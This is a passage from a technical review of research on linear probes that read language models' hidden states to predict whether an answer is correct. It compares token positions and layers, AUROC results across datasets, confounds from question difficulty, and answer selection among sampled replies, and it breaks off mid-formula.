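# Where language models encode the correctness of their answers: answer tokens and intermediate layers

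## Hidden states, token positions and probes

Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give wrong answers as fluently as right ones. As a model writes, it also computes many numbers that never appear in the text. A small classifier trained on these numbers, called a probe, can often predict whether the answer is right. How well a probe does depends on which word or punctuation mark in the exchange its numbers come from, and how deep in the model's computation they are.

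### One reply as a grid

In an example from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* by Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), a user asks for the capital of Connecticut and the model replies "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". The model processes this text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Suppose the reply ends with a full stop after "city" and has twelve tokens, with "Hartford" split into "Hart" and "ford" and each punctuation mark counted as one token.

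The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from other tokens, and a small network then transforms the result. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the newest token to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

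Attention in these models is causal, meaning that a token's hidden states can draw only on that token and earlier ones. The hidden state at "is" may reflect a leaning towards "Hartford", since the model picks "Hart" from it, but it cannot reflect the finished choice. If the model samples its words at random and answers "Hartford" on one try and "New Haven" on the next, the hidden states at the end of the question are identical both times, so a probe there has to give the right and the wrong answer the same score.

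One reply produces a grid of hidden states, with a row for each layer and a column for each token. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) studied OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Both models have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in every hidden state. In either model, the twelve tokens about Hartford would produce 384 hidden states, and the last token of the question would add 32 more. A probe can take any one of these hidden states as its input.

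### The probe and its score

Most of the probes in this field are linear. They compute

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is right. Training adjusts w and b and leaves the language model unchanged. Azaria and Mitchell used a slightly larger probe, a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. If a probe does better than guessing on questions outside its training set, the hidden state contains information about whether the answer is right.

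The training labels come from the model's own replies, so each model needs its own set. Orgad and colleagues put questions with known answers to four models and dropped refusals. In most of their ten datasets, they marked a reply as right if the reference answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. Most datasets had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. They held out a fifth of the training examples to choose the layer; picking the best of 32 layers on the test questions would have inflated the result. Azaria and Mitchell tested each classifier on a topic absent from its training data, such as cities, so that it could not succeed just by learning what true sentences about that topic look like.

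The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Suppose a probe gives three right answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three wrong answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

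With a cut-off at 0.5, the same probe would classify only four of the six answers correctly. AUROC measures only the ranking, so it doesn't depend on the cut-off. In practice, accuracy can be much lower than AUROC. Azaria and Mitchell tested their last-layer classifier on 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had generated. It reached an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 62%, because it classified too many statements as true. When they used 30% of the statements to find a better cut-off, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

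### Names for the positions

Orgad and colleagues define the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of what the model writes afterwards. In the example, these are "Hart" and "ford". The other positions are named after the question, the answer or the end of the reply.

| Position | In the example | What its hidden state can draw on |
|---|---|---|
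| End-of-question token | Last token of the prompt | The question only |
| First exact answer token | "Hart" | The question and the reply as far as "Hart" |
| Last exact answer token | "ford" | The question and the reply as far as the full name |
| Post-answer token | The comma | All of that and the comma |
| Last generated token | The full stop | The question and the whole reply |
| Average over tokens | Mean of all twelve | Every token of the reply, with equal weight |

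Many models end a reply with an invisible end-of-sequence marker, and papers differ on whether the "last" token is that marker or the one before it. The exact answer tokens are not marked in a free-form reply, so researchers have to locate them. Orgad and colleagues used simple rules when a task allowed only a few possible answers. For open questions, they searched the reply for the reference answer, and if that failed, they had a language model copy the short answer out of the reply. In a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, four models extracted the answers from their own replies with success rates of 95% to 99%.

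### Where earlier studies probed

The earliest of the well-known studies, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), used the last token of the question to estimate the probability that a model knew the answer, without reference to any particular answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question to measure how often the model was right, then trained an extra output on that token. They also retrained the whole model along with it, so this was not a probe in the strict sense. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia questions. When the task was to fill in the missing last word of a passage, its AUROC was 0.61, still with training only on trivia. The researchers worried that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general. As a partial check, they compared two models of similar ability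 and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

Azaria and Mitchell took hidden states from the final word of a statement. The model mostly read ready-made statements, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". They expected the last layer to be mainly involved in predicting the next token and the earliest layers in processing low-level features of the text, so they tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 as well as the last layer, 32.

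Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, also used the hidden state of the last token, taken at the middle layer, because they considered that token to capture the meaning of the whole sentence. They sampled ten replies to the same question and, without training a probe, computed a score that rises as the ten hidden states spread apart, since scattered replies suggest that the model is guessing. They report that the last token worked better than an average over tokens, but the comparison they plot sets the last token in a middle layer against the average in the final layer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the token choice.

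Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, compared probes at two positions across all layers: the last token of the question and the last token of the reply before the end-of-sequence marker. Probing the question token could save compute by giving a warning before the model had written anything. Their main probes predicted semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, and did only slightly worse at the question token than at the end of the reply. They also trained probes to predict correctness, for comparison.

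In most of this work, the text ended at or near the answer. "Aruba", for example, is both the last word of its sentence and the word that makes it true, and Kossen and colleagues' short replies averaged about 15 characters. The choice between the last exact answer token and the last generated token matters only when a model keeps generating text after the answer, as in the Hartford reply. Orgad and colleagues found that probes on such replies generally did best at the exact answer. The final token is still the usual choice. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) and *LUMOS* (2026) both apply Azaria and Mitchell's method there, though *LUMOS* uses a question followed directly by one answer option, so its text also ends at the answer.

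### Output probabilities as a rival

A probe needs access to the inside of a model and a set of labelled answers. It ought therefore to beat methods that use only the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. The simplest of these averages over the tokens of the reply:

−(1/T) Σ log p(token t | question and earlier tokens),

where T is the number of tokens and a high value means low confidence. Averaging has an obvious weakness. Let the model give "Hart" a probability of 0.5 and each of the other eleven tokens 0.99. The typical (geometric mean) probability is then about 0.94, which looks confident, although the only choice that mattered was a coin toss. Taking the minimum instead returns 0.5. The results of Chen and colleagues fit this picture. With the model LLaMA-7B, the average gave an AUROC of 0.84 on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, but only 0.64 on CoQA,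 a set of conversational questions with longer answers.

The raw probability of a whole sentence is an even worse guide to its truth, because it falls with each added word, and falls further when the word is rare. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7b gave the false sentence "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". Their classifier scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.90.

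Other baselines require extra output from the model. For P(True), Kadavath and colleagues showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of the "true" option as the score. Sampling methods generate several answers and measure how much they vary. These methods can fail when a question has many good answers. On one set of programming problems, variation became a less reliable indicator of correctness as models grew, because the larger models wrote many different programs that all worked.

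The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state, so a probe could succeed by recovering the same confidence that the output already shows. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how much hidden states improve a detector that already has the output-side information. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. The identifier alone already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, which left little room for improvement.

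Features of the question may also explain a probe's accuracy. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline built from the prompt, and it did 2.5 points worse on questions classed as obscure. Both differences were within the noise. A high AUROC alone is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found anything specific to the answer.

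### Signals a probe can read and signals the model uses

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information that predicts correctness, but that information may be just the type or topic of the question. Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy probes scored surprisingly high even in early layers on one biomedical dataset, and traced this to the dataset's many yes-or-no questions. Such questions allow few different answers, so a probe could do well just by recognising them. A correctness probe could likewise do well by recognising the topic if the model is good at geography and bad at chemistry.

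Researchers disagree about whether to expect a model to represent correctness at all. Azaria and Mitchell argue that it should, because the truth of a sentence affects what is likely to come next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to call this a misconception; after the true version, it is more likely to discuss the other planets. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* argues that a model must encode its decision to refuse, because that decision is its own, but need not represent correctness, which is a relation between its output and the world. Azaria and Mitchell's argument seems strongest for well-known errors that people often correct in writing. It gives much less reason to expect a signal about an obscure town's population.

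A real signal in the hidden states may still have no effect on what the model writes. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's own text did, so the hidden states held information that the answers did not reflect. To show that a model uses a signal, an experimenter has to change the hidden state, or block later tokens from drawing on it, and see whether the output changes.

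## Probing every layer and token of the same answer

Comparing positions fairly requires probing the same replies, with the same labels, at every token and layer. Orgad and colleagues (ICLR 2025) did this for four models and found the strongest correctness signal at the exact answer tokens, usually in the middle to later layers. Averaged over ten datasets, probes at the last exact answer token scored 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC higher than probes at the last generated token, depending on the model. On individual datasets, the difference ranged from a gain of 0.32 to a small loss.

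### Models, questions and probes

The four models are the base and instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Base models are trained only to continue text, and instruct models are also trained to follow instructions. The code that Orgad and colleagues used specifies version 0.3 of the base Mistral model but version 0.2 of the instruct one, so differences between those two may not come from instruction training alone.

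Three of the ten datasets, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, test recall of facts. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and Movies questions are about who played a given character in a given film. Two more datasets, HotpotQA with Wikipedia documents and Natural Questions with context, supply a text to answer from. The task in Winobias and Winogrande is to identify which of two people or things a pronoun refers to. In NLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Math consists of arithmetic word problems, and IMDB consists of film reviews to classify as positive or negative.

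The models answered in free text. Many earlier studies put sample questions with short answers into the prompt so that the model would answer immediately. Orgad and colleagues did this only for IMDB, with a single sample, because the models otherwise did not keep to the permitted labels. The models always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so each question had exactly one reply.

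Each probe was a logistic regression, the linear formula given earlier, with the default settings of a standard software library. It took as input the output of the small network inside a layer, which the model adds to the running hidden state. Using the hidden state itself or the attention outputs worked about as well in preliminary tests. For the main scores, the researchers chose the best layer separately for each token position, so a score at the answer and a score at the end of the reply may come from different layers.

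Because of memory limits, the code builds the full map of layers and tokens from 1,000 examples, while most of the main scores use 10,000 training examples. Each probe has about 4,096 weights, more than the number of examples, so it can fit its training data almost perfectly, and the score in any one cell of the map is noisy. The overall shape of the map is therefore more reliable than the exact location of its highest value.

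### Locating the exact answer

In Winobias, Winogrande, IMDB and NLI, only a few answers are possible, and the code picks out the answer as the model generates it. When the search for the reference answer failed on an open question, the researchers asked Mistral 7B Instruct to copy the short answer from the reply, or to write "NO ANSWER" if there was none. A copied answer counted only if it appeared word for word in the reply, and Mistral had up to five tries.

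The researchers dropped every question for which this procedure found no valid answer, because a failed extraction could itself have signalled a wrong reply. This probably removed few questions, since the procedure had high success rates in their trial on trivia questions. But it means the test covers only replies that contain a definite answer. A detector in everyday use would also have to handle evasive and confused replies, which have no exact answer token to probe.

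The procedure also treats right and wrong answers differently. A right answer normally matches the reference, so a text search can find it, but a language model has to find the wrong ones. The two methods may disagree about where an answer ends. The search would stop at "Hartford" for a right answer, while the model might copy "New Haven, Connecticut" for a wrong one, making the last exact answer token part of the state's name. A probe could learn to recognise such differences and appear to detect errors. Orgad and colleagues say that a language model could extract all the answers, but that they mixed the two methods for efficiency. Repeating the experiment with one method for every answer would show whether this matters. It can't affect the four datasets with fixed choices, since those need no separate extraction.

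*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) objects that a detector in use has no reference answer to search for, and that a second model adds computation. The paper therefore uses the last token of the first sentence as a stand-in for the answer.

### The signal along the reply

For Mistral's instruct model on TriviaQA, a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.76 at the end-of-question token, before the model has written anything. The signal weakens as the reply begins, then peaks at the answer, with 0.85 at the last exact answer token and 0.86 at the token after it. It falls to 0.73 and 0.71 at the last two tokens of the reply. In the full map, the signal usually rises again near the end of the reply but stays below the peak. For Llama's instruct model on TriviaQA, it rises from 0.75 at the second-last token to 0.81 at the last. Orgad and colleagues report the same general pattern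 for nearly all datasets and models.

They interpret the early signal as information about the model's general ability to answer the question. The later dip seems plausible for a reply that opens with "The capital of Connecticut is", since those words mostly repeat the question and would be the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

The peak arises because the signal becomes easier to read, even though the answer adds no outside information. With greedy decoding, the question completely determines the reply, so anything a probe finds at "Hartford" was already implied in some form by the hidden states of the question. By the end of the answer, however, the model has done more computation, and its choice is explicit in the text. A linear probe can then combine the question and the answer without having to work out what the answer will be.

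Probing the last exact answer token gave better results than probing the first one or the token before the answer. This makes sense if the probe needs the whole answer, since "Hart" could still become "Hartlepool". The post-answer token did about as well as the last exact answer token overall, but in all four models it was better by 0.01 to 0.02 on Movies and worse by 0.03 to 0.05 on Winobias. It was better on Movies possibly because an actor's name can continue, as when "Jr." follows "Robert Downey", so only the next token shows where the name ends.

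*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) tested several models and found that the first token of a hallucinated span is easier to detect than the tokens that follow. This seems to contradict the advantage of the last token, but the task was to classify each token separately as hallucinated or not, using signals such as the model's uncertainty. Uncertainty should be greatest at the token that largely determines the rest. After "Hart", for example, "ford" follows almost automatically. A correctness probe has to judge the completed answer, so a later position can be better even if the model was more uncertain earlier.

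### Scores on ten datasets

For the two base models, probes at three positions gave these AUROCs:

| Dataset | Mistral: end of question | Mistral: last generated | Mistral: last exact answer | Llama: end of question | Llama: last generated | Llama: last exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| HotpotQA | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
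| Movies | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA with documents | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Natural Questions with context | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Math | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Winobias | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Winogrande | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| NLI | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
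| IMDB | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The instruct models show a similar average gain. The next table gives five of the datasets and the mean of all ten.

| Dataset | Mistral Instruct: last generated | Mistral Instruct: last exact answer | Llama Instruct: last generated | Llama Instruct: last exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
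| Movies | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Math | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Winobias | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| IMDB | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

In both base models, probes on the exact answer score higher than probes on the last generated token for nine of the ten datasets. The exception is Movies, where they score 0.01 and 0.02 lower. The largest gain is for the base Llama model on Winobias, from 0.59 to 0.91. Across all four models, the gains on Math are between 0.13 and 0.18, while those on TriviaQA vary from 0.01 to 0.14. The average gain of about 0.1 is therefore a poor guide to the gain on a particular task.

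Probing the end-of-question token works surprisingly well. In the base models, its mean score is only 0.02 to 0.04 below that of the last generated token, which comes after the whole reply. On Winobias, it scores well above the last generated token. For the base Mistral model on NLI, it also beats the exact answer, at 0.88 against 0.84. A late position can draw on everything before it, but the model may no longer hold the relevant information there in a form that a linear probe can read.

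Some of the gain comes from the weakness of the last token. In the base Mistral model, moving the probe back by one token raises the mean AUROC over the ten datasets from 0.75 to 0.79, about halfway to the exact answer token's 0.83. The IMDB scores suggest why. The second-last token and the exact answer token have the same AUROC and margin of error, and so do the last token and the post-answer token. The reply was therefore probably a label followed by one more token, with an AUROC of 0.95 at the label and 0.85 at the token after it. In the base Llama model, the second-last and last tokens both have means of about 0.74, so the exact answer token's advantage there doesn't depend on a weak last token.

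### Probes against output probabilities

Locating the answer also helps methods that use only the model's output. One of them takes the lowest logit in the reply, where a logit is a token's raw score before the model converts it to a probability. When Orgad and colleagues restricted this method to the exact answer tokens, its AUROC for Mistral's instruct model rose from 0.63 to 0.75 on TriviaQA and from 0.51 to 0.71 on Math, but fell from 0.59 to 0.53 on Winobias. The improvements fit the Hartford example, in which a single uncertain choice is surrounded by many predictable words.

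The fuller results include exceptions to the researchers' claim that their probe "consistently outperforms all other baselines". For the base Mistral model on TriviaQA, the baseline that uses the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens scores 0.85, and the probe scores 0.84. For the base Llama model, both methods score 0.82. Across the three datasets that test memory for facts, the probe averages 0.81 in both base models, while the baseline averages 0.79 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama. On these datasets, a user who can find the answer tokens would gain little from probing the base models' hidden states.

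The probe's large lead comes from the four datasets with fixed choices, where it averages 0.84 for the base Mistral model and 0.87 for the base Llama model, while the lowest probability averages about 0.6 for both. On these tasks, the hidden states clearly contain information that the output probabilities do not show. That information could be a regularity of the dataset or a sign that the model has made a mistake.

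### The answer's identity as a clue

When a task has few possible answers, the answer can help to predict whether it is wrong. Suppose a model labels 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and leans towards "positive". It answers "positive" 580 times, 490 of them correctly, and "negative" 420 times, 410 of them correctly. A probe that recognised only the word "negative", and scored it higher than "positive", would reach an AUROC of 0.68 without any information about the reviews. The word is easiest to recognise at the answer token, so this shortcut would produce a peak exactly where the researchers found one.

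Winobias allows a more elaborate version because its sentences mention two occupations, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. For example, a developer argues with a designer because "she", meaning the developer, dislikes the design. A model with a gender bias will tend to answer "designer", and will answer "developer" mainly when the sentence strongly favors that answer. Answers that go against the stereotype will then be right more often than answers that follow it. A probe at the answer token could learn this rule from the pronoun and the occupation. This may be a useful way to detect a common type of error in this dataset, but it does not require any signal from the model that the particular answer is wrong.

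The base models' results are consistent with some effect of this kind. On the four datasets with fixed choices, the mean gain from probing at the exact answer instead of the last generated token is 0.15 for Mistral and 0.12 for Llama. On the other six datasets, it is 0.04 for Mistral and 0.08 for Llama.

However, Mistral's instruct model gains more on some open questions (0.14 on TriviaQA and 0.18 on Math) than on fixed choices (0.10 on Winobias and 0.05 on IMDB). TriviaQA has too many different answers for a probe to learn an error rate for each. Winogrande also doesn't fit the objection well, because its two candidate answers change from sentence to sentence. The answer's identity therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole peak, though it could explain much of it on IMDB, NLI and Winobias. Controls that present an answer without its question can measure this effect directly.

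Open questions have milder versions of the same problem. Orgad and colleagues repeatedly sampled Mistral's instruct model on a question about how many years remained until a date shortly before a building's 200th anniversary. The right answer is 95, and the wrong answers they list include "2035" and "3 years before the 200th anniversary". A probe could reject both without checking the arithmetic, because they don't look like a number of years. Some of the very high scores on Math might come from cases like these.

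On NLI, the average logit of the exact answer tokens reached an AUROC of 0.93 for the base Mistral model, higher than any of the probes. The average probability of the same tokens had an AUROC of 0.02, so it ranked the wrong answer above the right one in 98% of pairs, which a measure of confidence should not do. Unless the 0.02 is a calculation error, the average probability may have indicated which label the model chose, with most errors falling on one label. For the base Llama model, the two AUROCs were 0.48 and 0.46, close to chance.

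Features of the question can raise scores too. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that HotpotQA mixes open questions with questions that offer two choices. Two-choice questions are easier to guess, so a probe can use the type of question as a shortcut to predict correctness, as it can with the yes-or-no questions in Kossen and colleagues' biomedical dataset. This shortcut is available at every position from the end of the question onwards, so it may inflate all the HotpotQA scores, but it doesn't by itself explain why probes do better at the exact answer than at the end of the reply.

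### Transfer from one task to another

Probe accuracy peaks at the answer tokens in tasks as different as trivia and pronoun resolution, but a probe trained on one task usually does poorly on another.

To test this, Orgad and colleagues took the best layer and token for each dataset, trained probes at that position on each of the other datasets, and applied them to the original one. If a probe's ranking was reversed, they flipped it, so no AUROC could fall below 0.5. Most scores were above 0.5, but few were much higher than the AUROC of the strongest logit method, which needs no training. The exceptions mostly involved tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, and among Winobias, Winogrande and NLI. They also transferred between TriviaQA and Math, but in one direction only, which the researchers could not explain. The researchers concluded that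 models have several separate ways of encoding truthfulness, each tied to a skill.

Later results complicate that conclusion. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that probes that predict success before the model starts its answer transfer weakly even within mathematics. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a probe trained on competition problems from the MATH dataset had an AUROC of 0.74 on that dataset and 0.52 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The two datasets surely require related skills, so a difference in skill cannot be the only obstacle to transfer.

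*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) attributes part of the poor transfer between datasets to the training data and the probe. In ordinary training data, right and wrong answers differ in length and phrasing, and a probe can learn those differences, which don't carry over to other datasets. The paper introduces a balanced labelling scheme with four classes, designed so that the answer alone gives no clue to correctness. Small non-linear probes scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher in AUROC than linear ones on the original dataset and beat them in five of six transfer tests. The paper concludes that models have a correctness signal that transfers between datasets. If so, the poor transfer of a linear probe trained in the usual way is weak evidence that each skill has its own signal. The findings also strengthen the objection about the answer's identity, since they confirm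 that a probe trained on ordinary labels can rely on shortcuts.

### Newer and larger models

Two model families with 7 and 8 billion parameters are a narrow basis for a general claim about language models. The method needs access to hidden states, so outside researchers can't repeat it on closed models, which include the most capable ones. Work on other open models supports parts of the pattern.

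Some papers rely on the finding without retesting it. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), for example, cites it as the reason for focusing on exact tokens and extends the idea to tokens in the question. In a question about the capital of South Carolina, the exact question tokens are "South Carolina" and "capital". Such citations show that researchers find the result useful, but they are not independent evidence for the peak.

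*ICR Probe* (2025) presents a detector that tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer and normally scores a whole reply. When the researchers applied it to single tokens in a handful of examples, it worked on the key tokens of an answer, such as "Cree", and was less reliable on frequent tokens that carry little information. This is consistent with what Orgad and colleagues found, but a few examples can't establish how large the difference is.

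The evidence from newer models is better for the beginning of the curve. With greedy decoding, linear probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* predicted success on MATH with an AUROC of 0.84 for a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.83 for one with 7 billion. On GSM8K, the probes reached 0.76 and 0.78. Orgad and colleagues had found 0.72 to 0.83 at the end of the question on their own Math dataset. The early signal thus persists in models with specialised training, though the newer experiments don't compare it with the signal at the answer.

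*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will call an external tool, such as a search engine, and maps their performance across both layers and positions. It tests Qwen3-4B, GLM-Z1-9B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, which all write out a chain of reasoning before they act. In the first two models, the probes do well before any text appears, dip early in the reasoning and recover later. On one of the two benchmarks, the dip comes after about 5% to 10% of the reasoning, and the best probes are in the middle to later layers. This map closely resembles the earlier one, but calling a tool, like refusing, is a decision the model makes and must represent, which need not be true of correctness. The similar pattern may reflect how models form and carry out any choice.

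### Confident errors and hard questions

Orgad and colleagues also examined which kinds of errors can be identified from the hidden states. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. For some questions, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half of the time. When asked which French Canadian became prime minister of Canada in 1968, for example, Mistral's instruct model answered "Jean Chrétien" 21 times; the right answer is Pierre Elliott Trudeau. Other questions produced more than ten different answers. In a third pattern, the model gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often. When asked which letter appears in no US state's name, it answered Q and X 15 times each.

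The researchers then trained probes on the original greedy replies to pick out each pattern from all the others. The results for the four models were:

| Pattern in 30 sampled answers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Right answer at least half of the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
| Right and wrong answers competing | 0.61–0.68 |
| Same wrong answer at least half of the time | 0.59–0.67 |

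A probe that measured only the model's confidence would produce a similar pattern of scores. It would easily separate questions on which the model is guessing from those it answers reliably, but it would score a confident mistake much like a confident right answer. All the scores are above 0.5, so the hidden states may hold something beyond confidence. The scores don't measure how many confident errors a correctness probe would catch, because each of these probes also had to distinguish its pattern from other kinds of error. They do suggest that confident errors are among the hardest to find, and users are especially likely to believe a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

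The main comparison of positions can't separate confidence in an answer from the difficulty of the question. It uses only one greedy reply per question, so right and wrong answers always come from different questions. A probe at "Hartford" may still be responding partly to how easy state capitals are. Sampling several answers to the same question can hold the question fixed, and the researchers partly did this when they used their probe to choose among the 30 answers.

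## Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question prevents a probe from using the question's difficulty to predict correctness. A probe at the end-of-question token scores exactly 0.5 on these pairs, because its input is the same for both answers. If a probe at a later token does better, the extra information must come from the words the model sampled and its processing of them.

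### How ordinary scores hide the difference

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes a confidence measure that gives every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard question 0.05. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. The measure has an AUROC of 0.90 over all answers, even though it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

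*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) splits the usual AUROC into two parts:

AUROC = (N_same × A_same + N_diff × A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff).

N_same is the number of pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and A_same is the share of those pairs in which the right answer scores higher. N_diff and A_diff are the same quantities for pairs from different questions. In the paper's experiments, 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions. A certainty measure based on the model's output scores had an A_diff of 0.801 and an A_same of only 0.583, so its combined AUROC was 0.799. The experiments did not use hidden states, but a probe's AUROC combines the two kinds of pairs in the same way.

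*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* measures how well the question alone predicts success. A classifier given only a small, separate text encoder's output for the question predicted whether Llama 3 8B Instruct would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets. The highest figure was for ParaRel, a set of factual questions, where a probe on Llama's own hidden states just before the answer reached 0.89. When the training and test questions came from different subject areas, the scores fell to 0.58 for the encoder and 0.70 for the probe. Llama's hidden states therefore seem to contain some information beyond the question's topic, but the probe's AUROC was only 0.06 higher than the encoder's on the original dataset.

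### Choosing among 30 sampled answers

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 replies to each question and used their probe at the last exact answer token to pick the one most likely to be right. They compared the accuracy of these picks with that of the greedy reply, a random choice and a majority vote. The majority vote is the most useful comparison because a probe that only detected the model's most frequent answer would do no better.

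| Model | TriviaQA: vote | TriviaQA: probe | Math: vote | Math: probe | Winobias: vote | Winobias: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The probe beat the vote in nine of the twelve cases, tied in two and lost in one. Its gains were up to 0.21 on Winobias but at most 0.04 on TriviaQA. Question difficulty can't explain these gains, because the answers compared are to the same question, but a probe can still use the form or identity of the answer, such as its fit with a gender stereotype in Winobias. TriviaQA has fewer such clues, so its small gains probably better reflect how well the probe detects correctness itself.

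The results vary greatly with the pattern of the 30 answers. These are the accuracies for Mistral's instruct model on TriviaQA:

| Pattern in 30 sampled answers | Greedy | Random | Vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right, with some errors | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, right at least once | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Right and wrong answers competing | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
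| More than ten different answers, right at least once | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Using the probe to choose answers, instead of greedy decoding, raises accuracy by 33 to 46 percentage points where the model has no preference for the right answer, and by one point where the model is mostly right. Orgad and colleagues take this as a sign that what the model encodes can differ from what it writes.

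Sorting the questions this way exaggerates the contrast. Where one wrong answer fills at least half of the samples, a majority vote fails, so any method that sometimes departs from the majority will look better. Departing from the majority lowers accuracy where the majority is right, and there the probe is ten points worse than the vote. Users don't know in advance which kind of question they have, so the overall change from 0.67 to 0.71 is the fairer measure of the benefit. Still, a random choice also departs from the majority, and it finds the right answer only 15% of the time in the second row, against 53% for the probe. For the base Mistral model the corresponding figures are 20% and 27%, which is much weaker evidence that the model internally encodes which answer is right.

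One question in the second row is which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. Mistral's instruct model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the right answer, once. A vote returns Caerleon, and a random choice has a 1 in 30 chance of picking Blaenavon. The probe picked Blaenavon, so it must have scored that reply above the other 29.

Orgad and colleagues list five examples of this kind, all of them successes. The list doesn't show how often the probe picks the right answer when only one of the 30 is right, or the wrong answer when only one is wrong. The probe chose a wrong answer on 47% of the questions in the second row and 11% of those in the first, but these figures don't separate out the questions with a 29-to-1 split.

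### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea of hidden knowledge into a measurement. For a question q and a scoring method S, they define

K(q) = (number of pairs with S(q, right answer) > S(q, wrong answer)) / (number of pairs),

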